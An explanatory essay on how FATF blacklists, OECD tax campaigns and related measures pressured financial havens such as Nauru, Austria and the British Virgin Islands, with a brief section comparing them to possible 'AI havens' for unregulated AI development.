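# Coordinated pressure on financial havens, from FATF blacklists to the global minimum tax, and its lessons for AI havens

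## Financial havens and the ways other states put pressure on them

A financial haven is a country or territory that attracts foreign business by offering lower taxes, more secrecy or laxer rules than the places the business comes from. Hines, in *Treasure Islands*, describes havens as mostly islands, with above-average incomes and, in nearly all cases, fewer than a million people. Some larger places, including Switzerland, Ireland and Singapore, have offered the same advantages.

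Since the 1990s, groups of large states have tried to make havens give up parts of this trade. Two bodies have led much of the work: the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries that drafts model rules for international tax. In 2000 the OECD named thirty-five havens that it judged uncooperative, most of them small island economies (Eden and Kudrle, *Tax Havens*, 2005). Treaties, automatic reporting of bank accounts and a minimum tax followed. The havens are still in business, and the British Virgin Islands, a Caribbean territory of the United Kingdom, took on 7,630 new companies in the first three months of 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier (BVI Finance, *BVI financial services sector records strongest first quarter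 since 2022*, 2026).

### What havens sell

Havens sell low tax, secrecy and lax supervision, and many sell more than one of them.

Ireland's treatment of Apple shows how low a company's tax can go. In 1991 and 2007 Ireland issued tax rulings to two Apple companies that had their legal seat there but did not count as Irish tax residents. The rulings let the companies exclude income from licences to Apple's intellectual property from their Irish profits, essentially on the ground that head offices outside Ireland managed those licences. MacRumors' *Apple Loses Major Tax Dispute in Europe, Must Pay Ireland €13 Billion* (2024) contrasts Ireland's official corporate tax rate of 12.5% with the European Commission's finding that Apple's effective tax rate, the share of its profit that it actually paid in tax, was between 0.005% and 1% from 2003 to 2014. At 0.005%, a company pays €50 on a million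 euros of profit.

The Commission called this an illegal subsidy and in 2016 ordered Ireland to recover the money, which it estimated at €13 billion. A lower court annulled the order in 2020, but the Court of Justice of the European Union restored it in 2024 (*Tax rulings*, 2024). Apple insisted throughout that it had no special deal. Ireland fought the order alongside Apple even though it stood to receive the €13 billion, which suggests that it valued keeping such companies more than the back tax.

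Secrecy works differently, because the customer's gain does not depend on the haven's tax rate. According to *The Campaign Against Tax Havens* (Kudrle and Eden 2003), Switzerland was already known for discretion when it made breach of bank secrecy a crime in 1934 and extended the protection to foreigners' accounts. A German saver who hid a Zurich account from the German authorities paid no German tax on the interest, whatever the Swiss charged their own residents. A haven that mainly offers to hide who owns money or companies is called a secrecy jurisdiction. *The Campaign Against Tax Havens* cites an estimate by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, that taxpayers complied on about 90% of domestic income but 30% of foreign income, where nobody withheld tax at source or reported effectively to the authorities.

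Companies can hide the owner of an account, just as banks can. Suppose a company holds the account, a second company in another territory owns the first, and a trust in a third territory owns the second. The beneficial owner is the real person at the end of that chain who controls the money or benefits from it. Under the standard wording, reproduced in the Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022), only a human being can be the ultimate beneficial owner, so an investigator cannot stop at another company. FATF tightened its rule in March 2022, and countries must now make sure that their authorities can get accurate and current information on the true owners of companies, according to the FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023).

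Shipping is the oldest familiar example of lax supervision. A ship is governed chiefly by the state whose flag it flies, wherever its owner lives, so owners from stricter countries have long registered their ships in Liberia and Panama to follow those states' rules on crews and safety instead of their own. Kudrle and Eden list some Liberian and Panamanian shipping firms and some Bermudan insurers among companies that are legally based in a haven but have almost no local ownership. In banking, lax supervision can make a customer's deposit riskier than it would be at a bank at home.

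Kudrle and Eden also distinguish havens that attract real business activity from those that attract only paperwork. They call Ireland, before it changed its laws, the prime example of a "production" haven. A firm that shifted its activities there changed what happened both in Ireland and in the country it moved them from. They class nearly all the Caribbean and Pacific havens as "sham" havens, which provide little more than an address for investment directed from elsewhere.

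### Why a small state gains from it

Fees from financial services brought the government of the British Virgin Islands $253.56 million in 2024, or 61% of its total revenue of $414.61 million, according to premier Natalio Wheatley's *2026 Budget Address* (2025). About 22,100 people have jobs in the territory, and its register holds a little over 375,000 active companies, or about seventeen for every worker, according to BVI News' *BVI companies generate $14B in tax revenues globally*. A company register needs clerks, lawyers and a decent court, but very little land.

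Small countries can also gain more than large ones from cutting tax rates. An island whose own firms earn $100 million a year collects $20 million at a 20% tax rate. If it cuts the rate to 1% and foreign companies respond by booking $10 billion of profit there, it collects $101 million. A large country whose firms earn $1 trillion would lose $190 billion a year from the same cut, and would need to attract $19 trillion of foreign profit to recover it. Wilson (2014) formalises this argument in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries*, where a small country gains most from undercutting because capital responds strongly to its tax rate. Wilson also reproduces a figure that puts the profits of US-controlled companies in Bermuda at 646% of Bermuda's GDP.

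Most of the loss from financial havens falls on other countries' treasuries. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, measures this loss by comparing profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, foreign companies booked about eight euros of profit for every euro they paid in wages, while local companies booked about half a euro. The paper counts foreign companies' profits above the local ratio as shifted from elsewhere. By this method, companies shifted to havens 34% of the profits they booked outside their home countries in 2023, at a cost of 8% of the world's corporate tax revenue.

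Some dispute that havens prosper at other countries' expense. In *Do Tax Havens Flourish?*, Hines reports that haven economies grew by 3.3% a year per person between 1982 and 1999, against 1.4% for the world. He thinks it unclear whether higher-tax countries paid for this growth, and points to research in which haven activity stimulated investment in nearby high-tax countries. As Wilson reports the argument, havens let a government keep a high tax rate on businesses that cannot leave, while mobile businesses pay less and stay. The British Virgin Islands' financial industry also claims to benefit other countries, crediting its companies with 2.3 million jobs and $14 billion a year in taxes worldwide.

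Whether havens harm other countries depends mainly on what mobile firms would do if they had to pay full tax. In Wilson's own model with Joel Slemrod, havens raise the cost of taxing capital everywhere, so other countries are better off without them. The 8% figure cannot settle the question, because it measures lost revenue and leaves out any investment that would have gone elsewhere if firms had paid in full. It does explain why finance ministries wanted to act.

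### What other states can withhold

A haven's customers are abroad, and so are the banks that move their money. When a shopkeeper in Tonga pays an American supplier in dollars, the shopkeeper's bank usually has no branch in the United States, so it sends a message to a New York bank where it keeps an account. The New York bank takes the money out of that account and passes it to the supplier's bank. This is correspondent banking. In 2016 the CPMI, a committee of central banks on payment systems, called it essential for cross-border customer payments. *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025) describes how each bank in the chain makes its own checks for sanctions and money laundering, and the repeated checks add cost and delay.

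The New York bank earns little from a small island's payments and carries the legal risk if any of them turn out to involve dirty money, so closing the account is often the cheapest option. Withdrawing in this way from a whole country or class of customers is called de-risking. The Pacific has lost 60% of its correspondent relationships since 2011, twice the world average, according to the World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025). Not all of this loss is due to pressure on havens. A World Bank diagnosis found that the small scale of the business mattered more than compliance, but small scale also means that a modest extra cost can be enough to end the relationship. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists trade, tourism, remittances and humanitarian aid among the things at risk. Seven island states have joined a $68 million project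 with World Bank funding that aims, among other things, to hire a replacement provider for countries that lose their last correspondent link in a major currency.

We therefore need to separate two meanings of "sovereignty". Legal independence is a status, meaning that no other state has the right to make the country's laws. Effective sovereignty is the real freedom to choose a policy, and it comes in degrees. Vanuatu, one of the seven, is an independent republic, and its parliament may pass any bank secrecy law. But it cannot make a bank in New York keep an account open for a bank in Port Vila. Kudrle and Eden noted in 2003 that other states' leverage over havens went well beyond tax and could ultimately extend to their financial links or even their air service.

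The British Virgin Islands elect their own government but are not independent. After an inquiry into the territory's governance, Britain held in reserve from 2022 an order that could have suspended the constitution, and revoked it only in 2025. In November of that year, The BVI Beacon reported that the premier, Natalio Wheatley, still described British limits on the territory's borrowing as a "straitjacket". Even so, the territory has had enough room to manoeuvre to build a company register with customers on several continents.

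### Four kinds of pressure

The campaigns have used four main instruments, and they differ most in who pays when a haven says no.

**Naming on a list.** A group of states publishes a blacklist of jurisdictions it judges uncooperative and says what they must do to get off it. *Effective Tax Blacklists* (Laffitte and Montagner, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can hurt a jurisdiction, through stigma and through formal sanctions. Stigma works by market enforcement, meaning that banks and investors pull back without any government ordering them to. The European Union's tax list adds sanctions, since every member state must apply at least one of four measures against listed jurisdictions, such as a withholding tax on payments to them.

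States lose very little by drawing up a list. A haven that refuses to comply can suffer far beyond its offshore trade, because importers and families receiving money from abroad use the same correspondent accounts as company agents. A list also has to include the important havens. Laffitte and Montagner find that the jurisdictions on the EU's list hold only about 1% of the profits that multinationals book abroad.

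Under a treaty to share information, a haven promises exchange on request, which means it will answer a foreign tax authority's questions about a named taxpayer. The authority must therefore already know whom to ask about. Wilson also reports the objection that havens have little reason to keep accurate ownership records. The treaties do little about multinationals, whose profit shifting is mostly legal and needs no secrecy. If a haven refuses to sign, only the state that wanted the data is worse off, unless it can threaten the haven with something else, usually a place on a blacklist.

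Under automatic exchange, banks report all accounts held by foreign residents every year, and the data go to the owners' home tax authorities, which don't need to suspect anyone first. A 2010 United States law backed this kind of reporting with a 30% tax on certain American payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers. If a haven refused to comply, its banks and their customers would lose money, which gives the banks a reason to lobby their government for compliance.

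More than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, although in 2026 they exempted US-based groups from parts of it. Suppose a haven taxes $100 million of profit at 5% and collects $5 million. Leaving allowances aside, another state may then collect the remaining $10 million. If the haven raises its rate to 15%, it collects the whole $15 million, and the company pays the same total. Keeping the low rate therefore loses the haven revenue and no longer gives the company a reason to stay.

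### Displacement, and the AI haven

The first question about each of these instruments is whether it changed behaviour or only displaced it, meaning that the targeted activity moved to places the rule does not reach. Kudrle and Eden observed displacement among secrecy havens, where demand rose for some as others became more willing to help foreign authorities. Some havens also cooperated selectively, helping with money laundering cases while keeping a lucrative business with customers whose only crime was tax evasion. A fall in one haven's deposits is therefore weak evidence that a rule changed behaviour unless someone has also checked deposits in the other havens and the same owners' companies, trusts and houses.

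The other question is whether the same tools would work on havens that sell something other than finance. The Tax Justice Network's *Tax competition and the race to the bottom* describes the "data haven", a state that lures technology companies with weak privacy rules and a promise of no oversight. An AI haven is a jurisdiction where developers could do AI work that other states judge dangerous, because local rules are absent or unenforced. Its government may court such work or have nobody able to inspect it.

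The comparison with finance is imperfect in one important way. A sham haven sells an address, which a company can change in days. Training a large AI model takes chips, electricity and buildings, so a place that hosted the training would be closer to a production haven, which is harder to set up and to move. A developer could still register the company in one country and rent the machines in another.

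## FATF's first blacklist, 1989 to 2006

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989 to examine how states were dealing with the profits of the drug trade. It had sixteen members and a one-year mandate. In 1990 it published forty recommendations. They said that states should make laundering drug money a crime and that bank secrecy should not get in the way of enforcing the recommendations. They also said that banks should identify their customers, keep records for at least five years and be allowed or required to report suspicious transactions. The recommendations were not law. FATF rests on no binding treaty and its members take part voluntarily, as Zerden (2022) explains in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*.

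Members checked each other's progress through mutual evaluations, which FATF still uses in a much longer form. Every few years, a small team of lawyers, bank supervisors and police officers from other member states visited a country and wrote a report, which all the members discussed. A government with a poor report had to come back and explain what it had done since. The early members considered publishing blacklists but rejected the idea, because they wanted FATF to work by sharing knowledge and by the embarrassment officials feel in front of colleagues they will meet again in a few months.

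That left out the havens. A state outside FATF did not attend its meetings and had nobody there to be embarrassed in front of.

### The Seychelles and Austria

In 1995 the Seychelles, an island state in the Indian Ocean, passed a law to attract very rich investors. Anyone who put at least $10 million into approved projects could receive immunity from prosecution and protection against seizure of their assets. The only exceptions were for violence and drug trafficking in the Seychelles, so a trafficker who had made a fortune in Europe could still qualify.

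FATF condemned the law on 1 February 1996 as "a serious threat to the integrity of the world's financial system". It could do no more itself, but its members could instruct their own banks. A bank normally needs a reason to report a payment. For the Seychelles, FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime, told American banks to examine any significant or unusual transaction and to report it unless they found a lawful business purpose that fitted the customer.

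The Seychelles did repeal the law, but slowly. *FATF Removes Warnings Against Seychelles* (Zagaris, 2000) reports that FATF announced the end of its warning on 12 October 2000. By then FATF had published its first blacklist, without the Seychelles on it, so fear of being added may have achieved what the warning alone had not. FinCEN withdrew the extra checks only in May 2003 (*Advisory*, 2003), more than two and a half years after FATF's announcement.

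Austria was a FATF member whose banks offered anonymous savings passbooks. Whoever held the book and knew its password could withdraw the money. This broke FATF's rule on identifying customers, and its reviewers had objected through most of the 1990s without result. In February 2000 the other members announced that they would suspend Austria on 15 June unless its government promised to abolish the passbooks by mid-2002 and put a bill before parliament. Parliament passed the law in time, and FATF dropped the threat. Banks stopped opening anonymous passbooks that November.

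A four-month public ultimatum thus achieved what years of peer review had not. But Austria had FATF membership to lose, unlike most havens. Its passbooks had also become awkward for the other members, who were about to criticise non-members for allowing anonymous accounts.

### How a country got onto the list and off it

FATF published its procedure for outsiders in the same month, under the name Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories. The procedure had 25 criteria, which fell into four groups:

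- gaps in financial regulation, such as anonymous accounts, excessive bank secrecy or no duty to report suspicious transactions
- company law that let owners stay hidden
- refusal to help foreign investigators or courts
- too few staff, or too little money, to enforce the rules

According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, members drew on their own experience to choose which jurisdictions to examine. Four regional groups of officials from member governments then collected each jurisdiction's laws, compared them with the criteria and drafted a report. The jurisdiction could comment on the draft and argue its case in face-to-face meetings. The plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, made the final decision.

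FATF examined 47 countries and territories in two rounds and blacklisted 23 of them. The first fifteen, in June 2000, were the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, the Cook Islands, Dominica, Israel, Lebanon, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Niue, Panama, the Philippines, Russia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The British Virgin Islands went through the same review but was not listed. In 2001 FATF added Egypt, Grenada, Guatemala, Hungary, Indonesia, Myanmar, Nigeria and Ukraine.

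Listing had an immediate effect, at least on paper. Members told their banks to pay special attention to business with the jurisdiction, much as they had done with the Seychelles. If its government still failed to act, FATF could call for countermeasures, such as stricter identification of customers, more reporting of transactions, and warnings to ordinary companies that deals there might involve money laundering. Members could also make it harder for the jurisdiction's banks to open branches in their territory. FATF used countermeasures against only three jurisdictions: Nauru in December 2001, Ukraine in December 2002 and Myanmar in November 2003.

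To get off the list, a government had to pass laws that closed the gaps FATF had named and then show that it was putting them into effect. FATF enforced the second condition from the start. The OECD Observer's *"Name and Shame" Can Work for Money Laundering* (2000) reported that by October 2000, four months after the first list, seven of the fifteen listed governments had passed new laws and five more had begun to do so or promised to. FATF welcomed the speed but thought it "premature" to remove anyone. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama were the first to leave the list, in June 2001.

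| Year | Added | Removed | On the list at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2001 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| 2002 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| 2003 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 2004 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2005 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2006 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first four jurisdictions to leave the list were all established financial centres. They had the most foreign business to lose and the lawyers and officials to write new statutes quickly, so their speed does not show which mattered more. Myanmar came off last, in October 2006, after more than five years on the list. It was then under a military government and already cut off from much of the world's finance.

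### Nauru

Nauru is a single Pacific island of 21 square kilometres with about 12,000 people. It had grown rich by mining phosphate for fertiliser, but by the 1990s the deposits were running out and its governments had wasted most of the savings. Selling bank licences was one of its few remaining sources of income. Nauru licensed about 400 shell banks, which have no office or staff in the country that licenses them.

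Money could pass through a Nauruan shell bank without ever reaching the island. A customer in Moscow paid into an account that the shell bank held with a larger bank elsewhere, and the money could then be sent anywhere under the shell bank's name instead of the customer's. A deputy chairman of Russia's central bank said in 1999 that $70 billion had left Russia for Nauru's banks in the previous year, or nearly $6 million for each inhabitant of Nauru. Nobody could check the figure properly because the banks kept no records that investigators could obtain.

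Nauru was on the first list. In June 2001 FATF gave it, Russia and the Philippines until the end of September to pass serious laws or face countermeasures. Russia and the Philippines met the deadline. Nauru passed an anti-laundering act in August, but FATF found it inadequate and gave Nauru two more months. FATF called for countermeasures on 5 December 2001, and Nauru amended the act the next day.

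FATF kept the countermeasures in place because the 400 banks were still there. Nauru now had a law against money laundering, but the banks served little purpose besides laundering money. Nauru abolished the shell banks in 2003. FATF lifted the countermeasures in October 2004 and took Nauru off the list a year later, more than five years after putting it on.

Some of the credit for this belongs to the United States, which was acting on its own at the same time. In December 2002 the US Treasury named Nauru a "primary money laundering concern", using a power that Congress had created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months later it proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for Nauruan banks. A shell bank without access to dollars has almost nothing to sell, so this threatened the trade far more directly than extra paperwork did. Most of the other listed places faced nothing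 comparable. Nauru had resisted the listing and countermeasures for more than a year, but gave way within months of the American threat, which suggests the threat was the stronger cause.

Nauru's finances probably mattered as well. From September 2001 Australia, a FATF member, paid the island to hold asylum seekers who had tried to reach Australia by boat. This gave Nauru a new income as its shell-bank business came under pressure, and made the government dependent on a country that wanted the shell banks gone. The state was still close to insolvent. By 2004 creditors were seizing its property abroad, and Australian officials had moved in to help run its finances. The state-owned Bank of Nauru had stopped functioning as a normal bank, so people lived mostly on cash. Mismanagement had ruined the bank, and the blacklist had little to do with it. But with its finances this weak, Nauru had few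 ways to replace the income it gave up.

### New laws, and the money that stayed

When Myanmar left the list, FATF judged the process "very successful", saying that all 23 jurisdictions had made significant progress and that many others had strengthened their systems too. The statement appears in *FATF Plenary* (2006), a notice from the Bahamas Financial Services Board, the trade body of a haven that had been on the first list.

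It is hard to dispute that the blacklist changed legislation. Places that had ignored the forty recommendations for a decade wrote them into law within months. The political scientist Jason Sharman quotes an official who said the prospect of blacklisting concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, saw clear evidence that governments changed their laws in direct response to the threat, although some complied only in part.

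It is less clear whether listing cost the havens money. If market enforcement worked as its supporters believed, banks and other investors should have withdrawn money from a haven after it was listed. Robert Kudrle tested this in 2009 by examining what they held and owed in the havens, and found no consistent effect. In some cases the sums rose after listing, and Kudrle concluded that investors were responding to other factors. In 2005 Donato Masciandaro had already suggested a reason for such rises, which is that a blacklist also advertises the havens to customers looking for banks that ask no questions. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) later found that FATF's lists had no effect on cross-border portfolio investment, which is mostly holdings of shares and bonds.

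These findings make it likely that governments were reacting mostly to what they feared would happen, but they do not prove that the list was harmless. A government that rushes a law through in four months may be avoiding the outflow that Kudrle was looking for, and some of the harm may have come as slower payments, which deposit figures do not capture. A threat that works through fear weakens once its targets notice that listing has few consequences.

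Neither the laws nor the deposits are good evidence of how much laundering took place. Launderers don't report their turnover, and most of the money in a haven is there for other reasons, so total deposits could easily rise while dirty money fell. If the shell banks' customers moved to another licensing country, Nauru's reform would count as a success on FATF's measure even though the business had only been displaced. FATF had no measure that could distinguish displacement from a real reduction in laundering. This gap has persisted. Zerden, reviewing Julia Morse's 2021 book on FATF's lists, notes that it does not examine whether the lists reduce laundering, and that Morse calls the question "crucial" for further study.

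FATF has since listed some of the 23 again. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Panama and the Philippines spent time on the grey list that FATF uses today, and Myanmar went onto its present blacklist in 2022. These later listings don't necessarily mean that the countries backslid, because FATF had made its standards much stricter by then and had begun to test whether laws worked in practice.

### Rules that the listed states had not written

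None of the 23 was a FATF member when it was listed. The members had written the recommendations, turned them into criteria for non-members, chosen whom to examine and adopted the final reports. A listed government could comment on the draft report but had no say in the standard. In principle it could refuse to comply, since nothing FATF published was binding, but Nauru's experience shows that a small state had little effective sovereignty.

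Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) argue in *Do Things Fall Apart?* that FATF's listing has implicit biases and burdens developing countries disproportionately, and that international institutions should rely less on the lists when dealing with a country. The first list only partly fits this criticism, since it included Israel, Liechtenstein and Russia. A stronger criticism of those years is that FATF members were exempt from the list. Austria, a member, still had anonymous accounts when FATF drew up its criteria. FATF warned it privately for years and then set a deadline, while a Pacific island with the same fault could expect to be listed publicly. However, FATF did threaten Austria publicly, and the threat was serious.

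FATF answered the objection mostly by bringing more countries into its review system. It relied on a network of regional bodies, such as the Caribbean group set up in 1992, whose members promise to follow FATF's standards and evaluate one another. The network now covers more than 200 economies. Zerden points out that it extended the rules to non-members without fundamentally changing how FATF is governed or who belongs to it. FATF did invite outside comments when it rewrote the recommendations in 2003. Russia became a full member that year, eight months after leaving the list, but Niue and Dominica, which left the list in the same month as Russia, did not become members.

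The list ended partly because of this quarrel. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, to which nearly all the listed states belonged, wanted assessments to be voluntary and the same for everyone. In 2002 they agreed to try out evaluations based on FATF's standard. In return, FATF agreed not to start a new round of its own reviews, and it never started another under the old procedure. The lists that replaced the blacklist also include FATF members, and Turkey was on one by 2022.

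## The OECD campaign against tax havens, 1996 to 2008

In May 1996, while FATF was working against money laundering, ministers from OECD member countries asked the organisation to develop measures against "harmful tax competition" and report by 1998. The G7 leaders backed the request at their Lyon summit that year. They worried that tax schemes designed to attract financial business and other activities that move easily across borders could erode other countries' tax revenue.

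The pressure came mainly from Europe. Kudrle, in *The OECD's Harmful Tax Competition Initiative and the Tax Havens*, traces the campaign to fears that members of the European Union were undercutting one another's taxes on companies and savers. Member states could not solve this among themselves, because a French saver who lost a good arrangement in Luxembourg could move the money to Jersey. In December 1997 the EU agreed a code of conduct on business taxation for its own members. Four months later the OECD approved its report, which also covered the havens.

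### Which low taxes counted as harmful

In *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998), the OECD did not object to low tax as such, and it denied that it was proposing a minimum rate. A country that taxed all its companies at 10%, published its rules and answered foreign tax authorities' questions had nothing to fear. The OECD used four tests to identify a tax haven:

- It charges no tax, or only a nominal one, on the income in question.
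- Its laws or administrative habits prevent it from giving other governments information about the taxpayers who benefit.
- Its rules, or the way officials apply them, are not open to view.
- It does not require the business done there to be substantial, so a company can book profits there with almost no staff or premises.

The OECD started with a low tax rate and usually needed the other tests to confirm that a jurisdiction was a tax haven. But zero tax could be enough if the jurisdiction also had a reputation as a place to escape tax.

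The report also covered harmful preferential tax regimes, which are low-tax schemes in countries that otherwise raise substantial revenue from income tax. For these regimes, the OECD tested for "ring-fencing" instead of substantial business. A government ring-fences a scheme when it keeps it separate from its own economy, for example by barring residents from using it. The OECD took this as a strong sign of harm, since a government that shields its own revenue from a tax break evidently expects the break to reduce someone's revenue.

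Members and havens faced different procedures. Members agreed to introduce no new harmful tax regimes, to list their existing ones within two years, and to remove the harmful features by April 2003. Companies already using a regime at the end of 2000 could keep its benefits until the end of 2005. The OECD planned to publish a list of havens and advised members to consider ending their tax treaties with them. It justified the difference by arguing that a country that relies partly on income tax loses revenue in a race to the bottom and may agree to end it, whereas a haven has no such revenue to protect.

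### The case against tax competition, and the case for it

The OECD argued that tax havens shift the tax burden and distort investment. A German who keeps untaxed savings in a haven still uses German roads and courts, which other taxpayers fund. If a government needs $100 billion and loses $10 billion because profits have moved abroad, it must cut services or collect more from things that can't move, such as wages and houses. Money also goes where the tax is lowest instead of where it would be most productive. The OECD had little data to support this argument. It reported that direct investment by G7 countries in low-tax Caribbean and Pacific jurisdictions had grown more than fivefold between 1985 and 1994, to over $200 billion, but that doesn't measure the lost revenue.

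Supporters of tax competition think it disciplines governments, because a finance minister who knows that investors can leave has a reason to spend carefully. Switzerland argued in 1998 that competition discourages "confiscatory" taxes. A remote country without natural resources may also have little besides a low tax rate to offer investors. In its 2001 progress report, the OECD itself credited competition with lower rates, broader tax bases and more efficient public spending. The argument is strongest for a country that openly taxes real investment lightly. It is much harder to apply to secrecy, because a hidden account lets one saver escape a tax that everyone else still pays.

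### Two members refuse

Luxembourg and Switzerland, both with large private banking industries, abstained when the OECD's Council approved the report on 9 April 1998. Switzerland had seriously considered a veto. Both thought the report was unbalanced because it targeted financial services and left out industry, and Luxembourg suspected that the real aim was to abolish bank secrecy. Each declared that the report did not bind it. Switzerland also warned that a repressive approach could make offshore centres more attractive. The abstentions did the campaign lasting damage, because the OECD was now asking Vanuatu for something it had failed to get from Switzerland.

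### Thirty-five names and a letter

The OECD identified 47 possible havens from published sources, sent them questions and discussed the answers with them. It decided that six did not meet its tests for a haven. Another six avoided being listed by promising reform before publication: Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus, Malta, Mauritius and San Marino. The OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) listed the remaining 35 that June. The Cayman Islands, one of the largest havens, escaped the OECD's list in the same month that FATF put it on its own.

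The OECD also named 47 "potentially harmful" tax schemes in 21 of its 29 member countries. They included Belgium's co-ordination centres, Ireland's International Financial Services Centre and a US regime for foreign sales corporations. But the OECD had not yet decided whether any of them was actually harmful, and members were to help judge their own schemes.

The list of 35 carried no penalty. The OECD planned a second list, of "uncooperative" havens, for 31 July 2001, and a government could stay off it by writing to the OECD's Secretary-General with a public commitment to end its harmful practices by the end of 2005. Within six months, the government also had to agree a detailed plan with the OECD, including one significant reform in the first year. It could not make its existing schemes more generous in the meantime. If it missed its targets and was no longer acting in good faith, the OECD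 would add it to the list.

A government that did not send the OECD a commitment letter faced "defensive measures". Members could tax payments to the haven, audit its customers more closely, end tax treaties with it, withhold non-essential aid or refuse tax deductions for payments made there. For example, a company in a country with a 35% tax rate might pay $1 million in fees to its own subsidiary on an island. Deducting the fee from its taxable profit would normally save it $350,000 in tax. Without the deduction, it loses this reason to use the island.

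These measures would have hurt the haven's core business more directly than FATF's warnings did. However, each member had to impose them under its own tax law, against its own companies, and was free not to. FATF could rely on banks' caution without waiting for a parliament to act.

### The level playing field

The small states began to organise after the list was published. Twenty-five of the 35 were current or former British colonies, and the Commonwealth gave them a forum shared with several OECD members. In January 2001 Barbados hosted a conference of more than 160 people, which set up a working group led by Australia and Barbados. According to *The Death of Tax Havens?* (Hishikawa, 2002), the group failed to agree on how to end harmful practices. In March the havens formed their own body, the International Tax and Investment Organisation.

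The havens' main demand was for a level playing field, meaning that OECD members and competing financial centres should have to accept the same terms. The OECD had itself used the phrase in 1998 to describe competition undistorted by tax. The havens made this demand partly on principle, complaining of a new colonial control under standards they had no part in setting. They also had a commercial reason. If the Cook Islands gave up secrecy and Switzerland did not, customers could move their accounts to Zurich. The Cook Islands would lose the fees, and the customers' home countries would still not get the tax.

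The havens accused the OECD of hypocrisy, and its timetable gave them good reason. A haven could face sanctions from the end of July 2001, while the OECD would not report on members' remaining harmful schemes until June 2003. The OECD gave havens until the end of 2005 to complete their reforms, the same final date as for companies using members' schemes. But the havens could still object to the sanctions and complain that Luxembourg and Switzerland had accepted nothing.

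### The United States changes its position

The United States had led the campaign under President Clinton. According to *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (Sullivan, 2007), the administration's February 2000 budget proposed two measures that the OECD would threaten a few months later. They would have required American taxpayers to report payments to havens and denied them tax credits on income from havens. The Bush administration at first continued this policy, and in February 2001 its Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, signed a G7 statement supporting the OECD project.

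A new group, the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, then lobbied Congress. Andrew Quinlan, a former Republican congressional staffer, ran it and worked closely with Daniel Mitchell, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Anti-tax Republicans wrote to O'Neill, as expected, but so did the Congressional Black Caucus, which feared for the "fragile economies" of neighbouring countries. On 10 May 2001 O'Neill announced that the United States would not support the OECD's effort to end harmful tax competition.

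In a letter to the other G7 finance ministers that June, O'Neill argued that countries must be free to use low taxes to attract investment. But O'Neill did not defend secrecy, and wanted the project to return to what the secretary called its "core element", which was getting specific information from other countries on request to catch tax evaders.

The OECD's progress report of November 2001 came close to what O'Neill had asked for. It made four changes:

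- Havens had until 28 February 2002 to commit themselves, seven months longer than before.
- They had twelve months instead of six to write their plans.
- Sanctions would not start any earlier for havens than for members with harmful schemes, which in practice meant April 2003.
- The OECD would no longer consider whether business in a haven was substantial when it decided who was uncooperative.

The last change removed the demand to end low-tax regimes. A company with no staff in a zero-tax haven might receive $100 million a year in royalties, the kind of arrangement the OECD wanted to end under its original tests. From November 2001 the haven could keep that arrangement and still count as cooperative if its government could find out who owned the company and would tell a foreign tax authority that asked. Belgium and Portugal abstained from the report, and Luxembourg complained that the project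 had moved further from its goal.

Sullivan thinks this change and the new deadline mattered little in practice. That is fair for individuals hiding money, Sullivan's main concern, but not for multinationals, which used such companies to shift profits. Large states did not agree to limit low taxation directly until the minimum tax of 2021. Alex Easson, whom Sullivan quotes, concluded in 2004 that the United States had hijacked the project to serve its own interest in catching individual evaders and launderers.

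### Seven uncooperative havens

Shortly before the second list came out, only 17 of the 35 havens had committed, according to the St. Croix Source. Most of the others signed in a rush. The British Virgin Islands' promise to exchange information became public on 3 April 2002, more than a month after the deadline (OECD 2002). Global Custodian's *OECD Renews Assault on Tax Haven Diehards* reported that Panama and Samoa made last-minute deals.

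On 18 April 2002 the OECD named seven uncooperative tax havens: Andorra, Liechtenstein, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Nauru and Vanuatu. It had concluded that Barbados, the Maldives and Tonga should not be listed as havens. The other 25 jurisdictions had committed to cooperate, which brought the total to 31 with the six early signers. Gabriel Makhlouf, who chaired the OECD's tax committee, called these commitments the project's "real success" (*The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens*).

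Many of the letters contained the "Isle of Man clause", under which a haven did not have to act until every listed haven and every OECD member, including Luxembourg and Switzerland, had accepted the same terms. In 2003 the condition was extended to competitors such as Hong Kong and Singapore. In Jason Sharman's words, the havens "were in effect not committed to anything".

The sanctions were never imposed, and the OECD later admitted publicly that it did not intend to pursue them. The list still shrank, because Nauru and Vanuatu soon made commitments, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands followed in 2007. Only three European principalities remained on it in September 2008.

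There is little sign that the campaign reduced tax evasion. Exchange on request needs a legal agreement between the two countries. By 2007, 30 OECD members and 33 committed havens could have signed 990 of these agreements with each other, but Sullivan found only about 15, with another 40 on the way. Deposits in Cayman banks by customers other than banks had roughly tripled since the project began, to about $610 billion. Not all of that was untaxed money, so the rise alone proves little. Kudrle tested the campaign's effect more carefully, with a statistical method that predicts a series from its own past. An effective campaign should have caused a break from the prediction, but Kudrle found no significant effect in the havens as a group or in the Cayman Islands alone.

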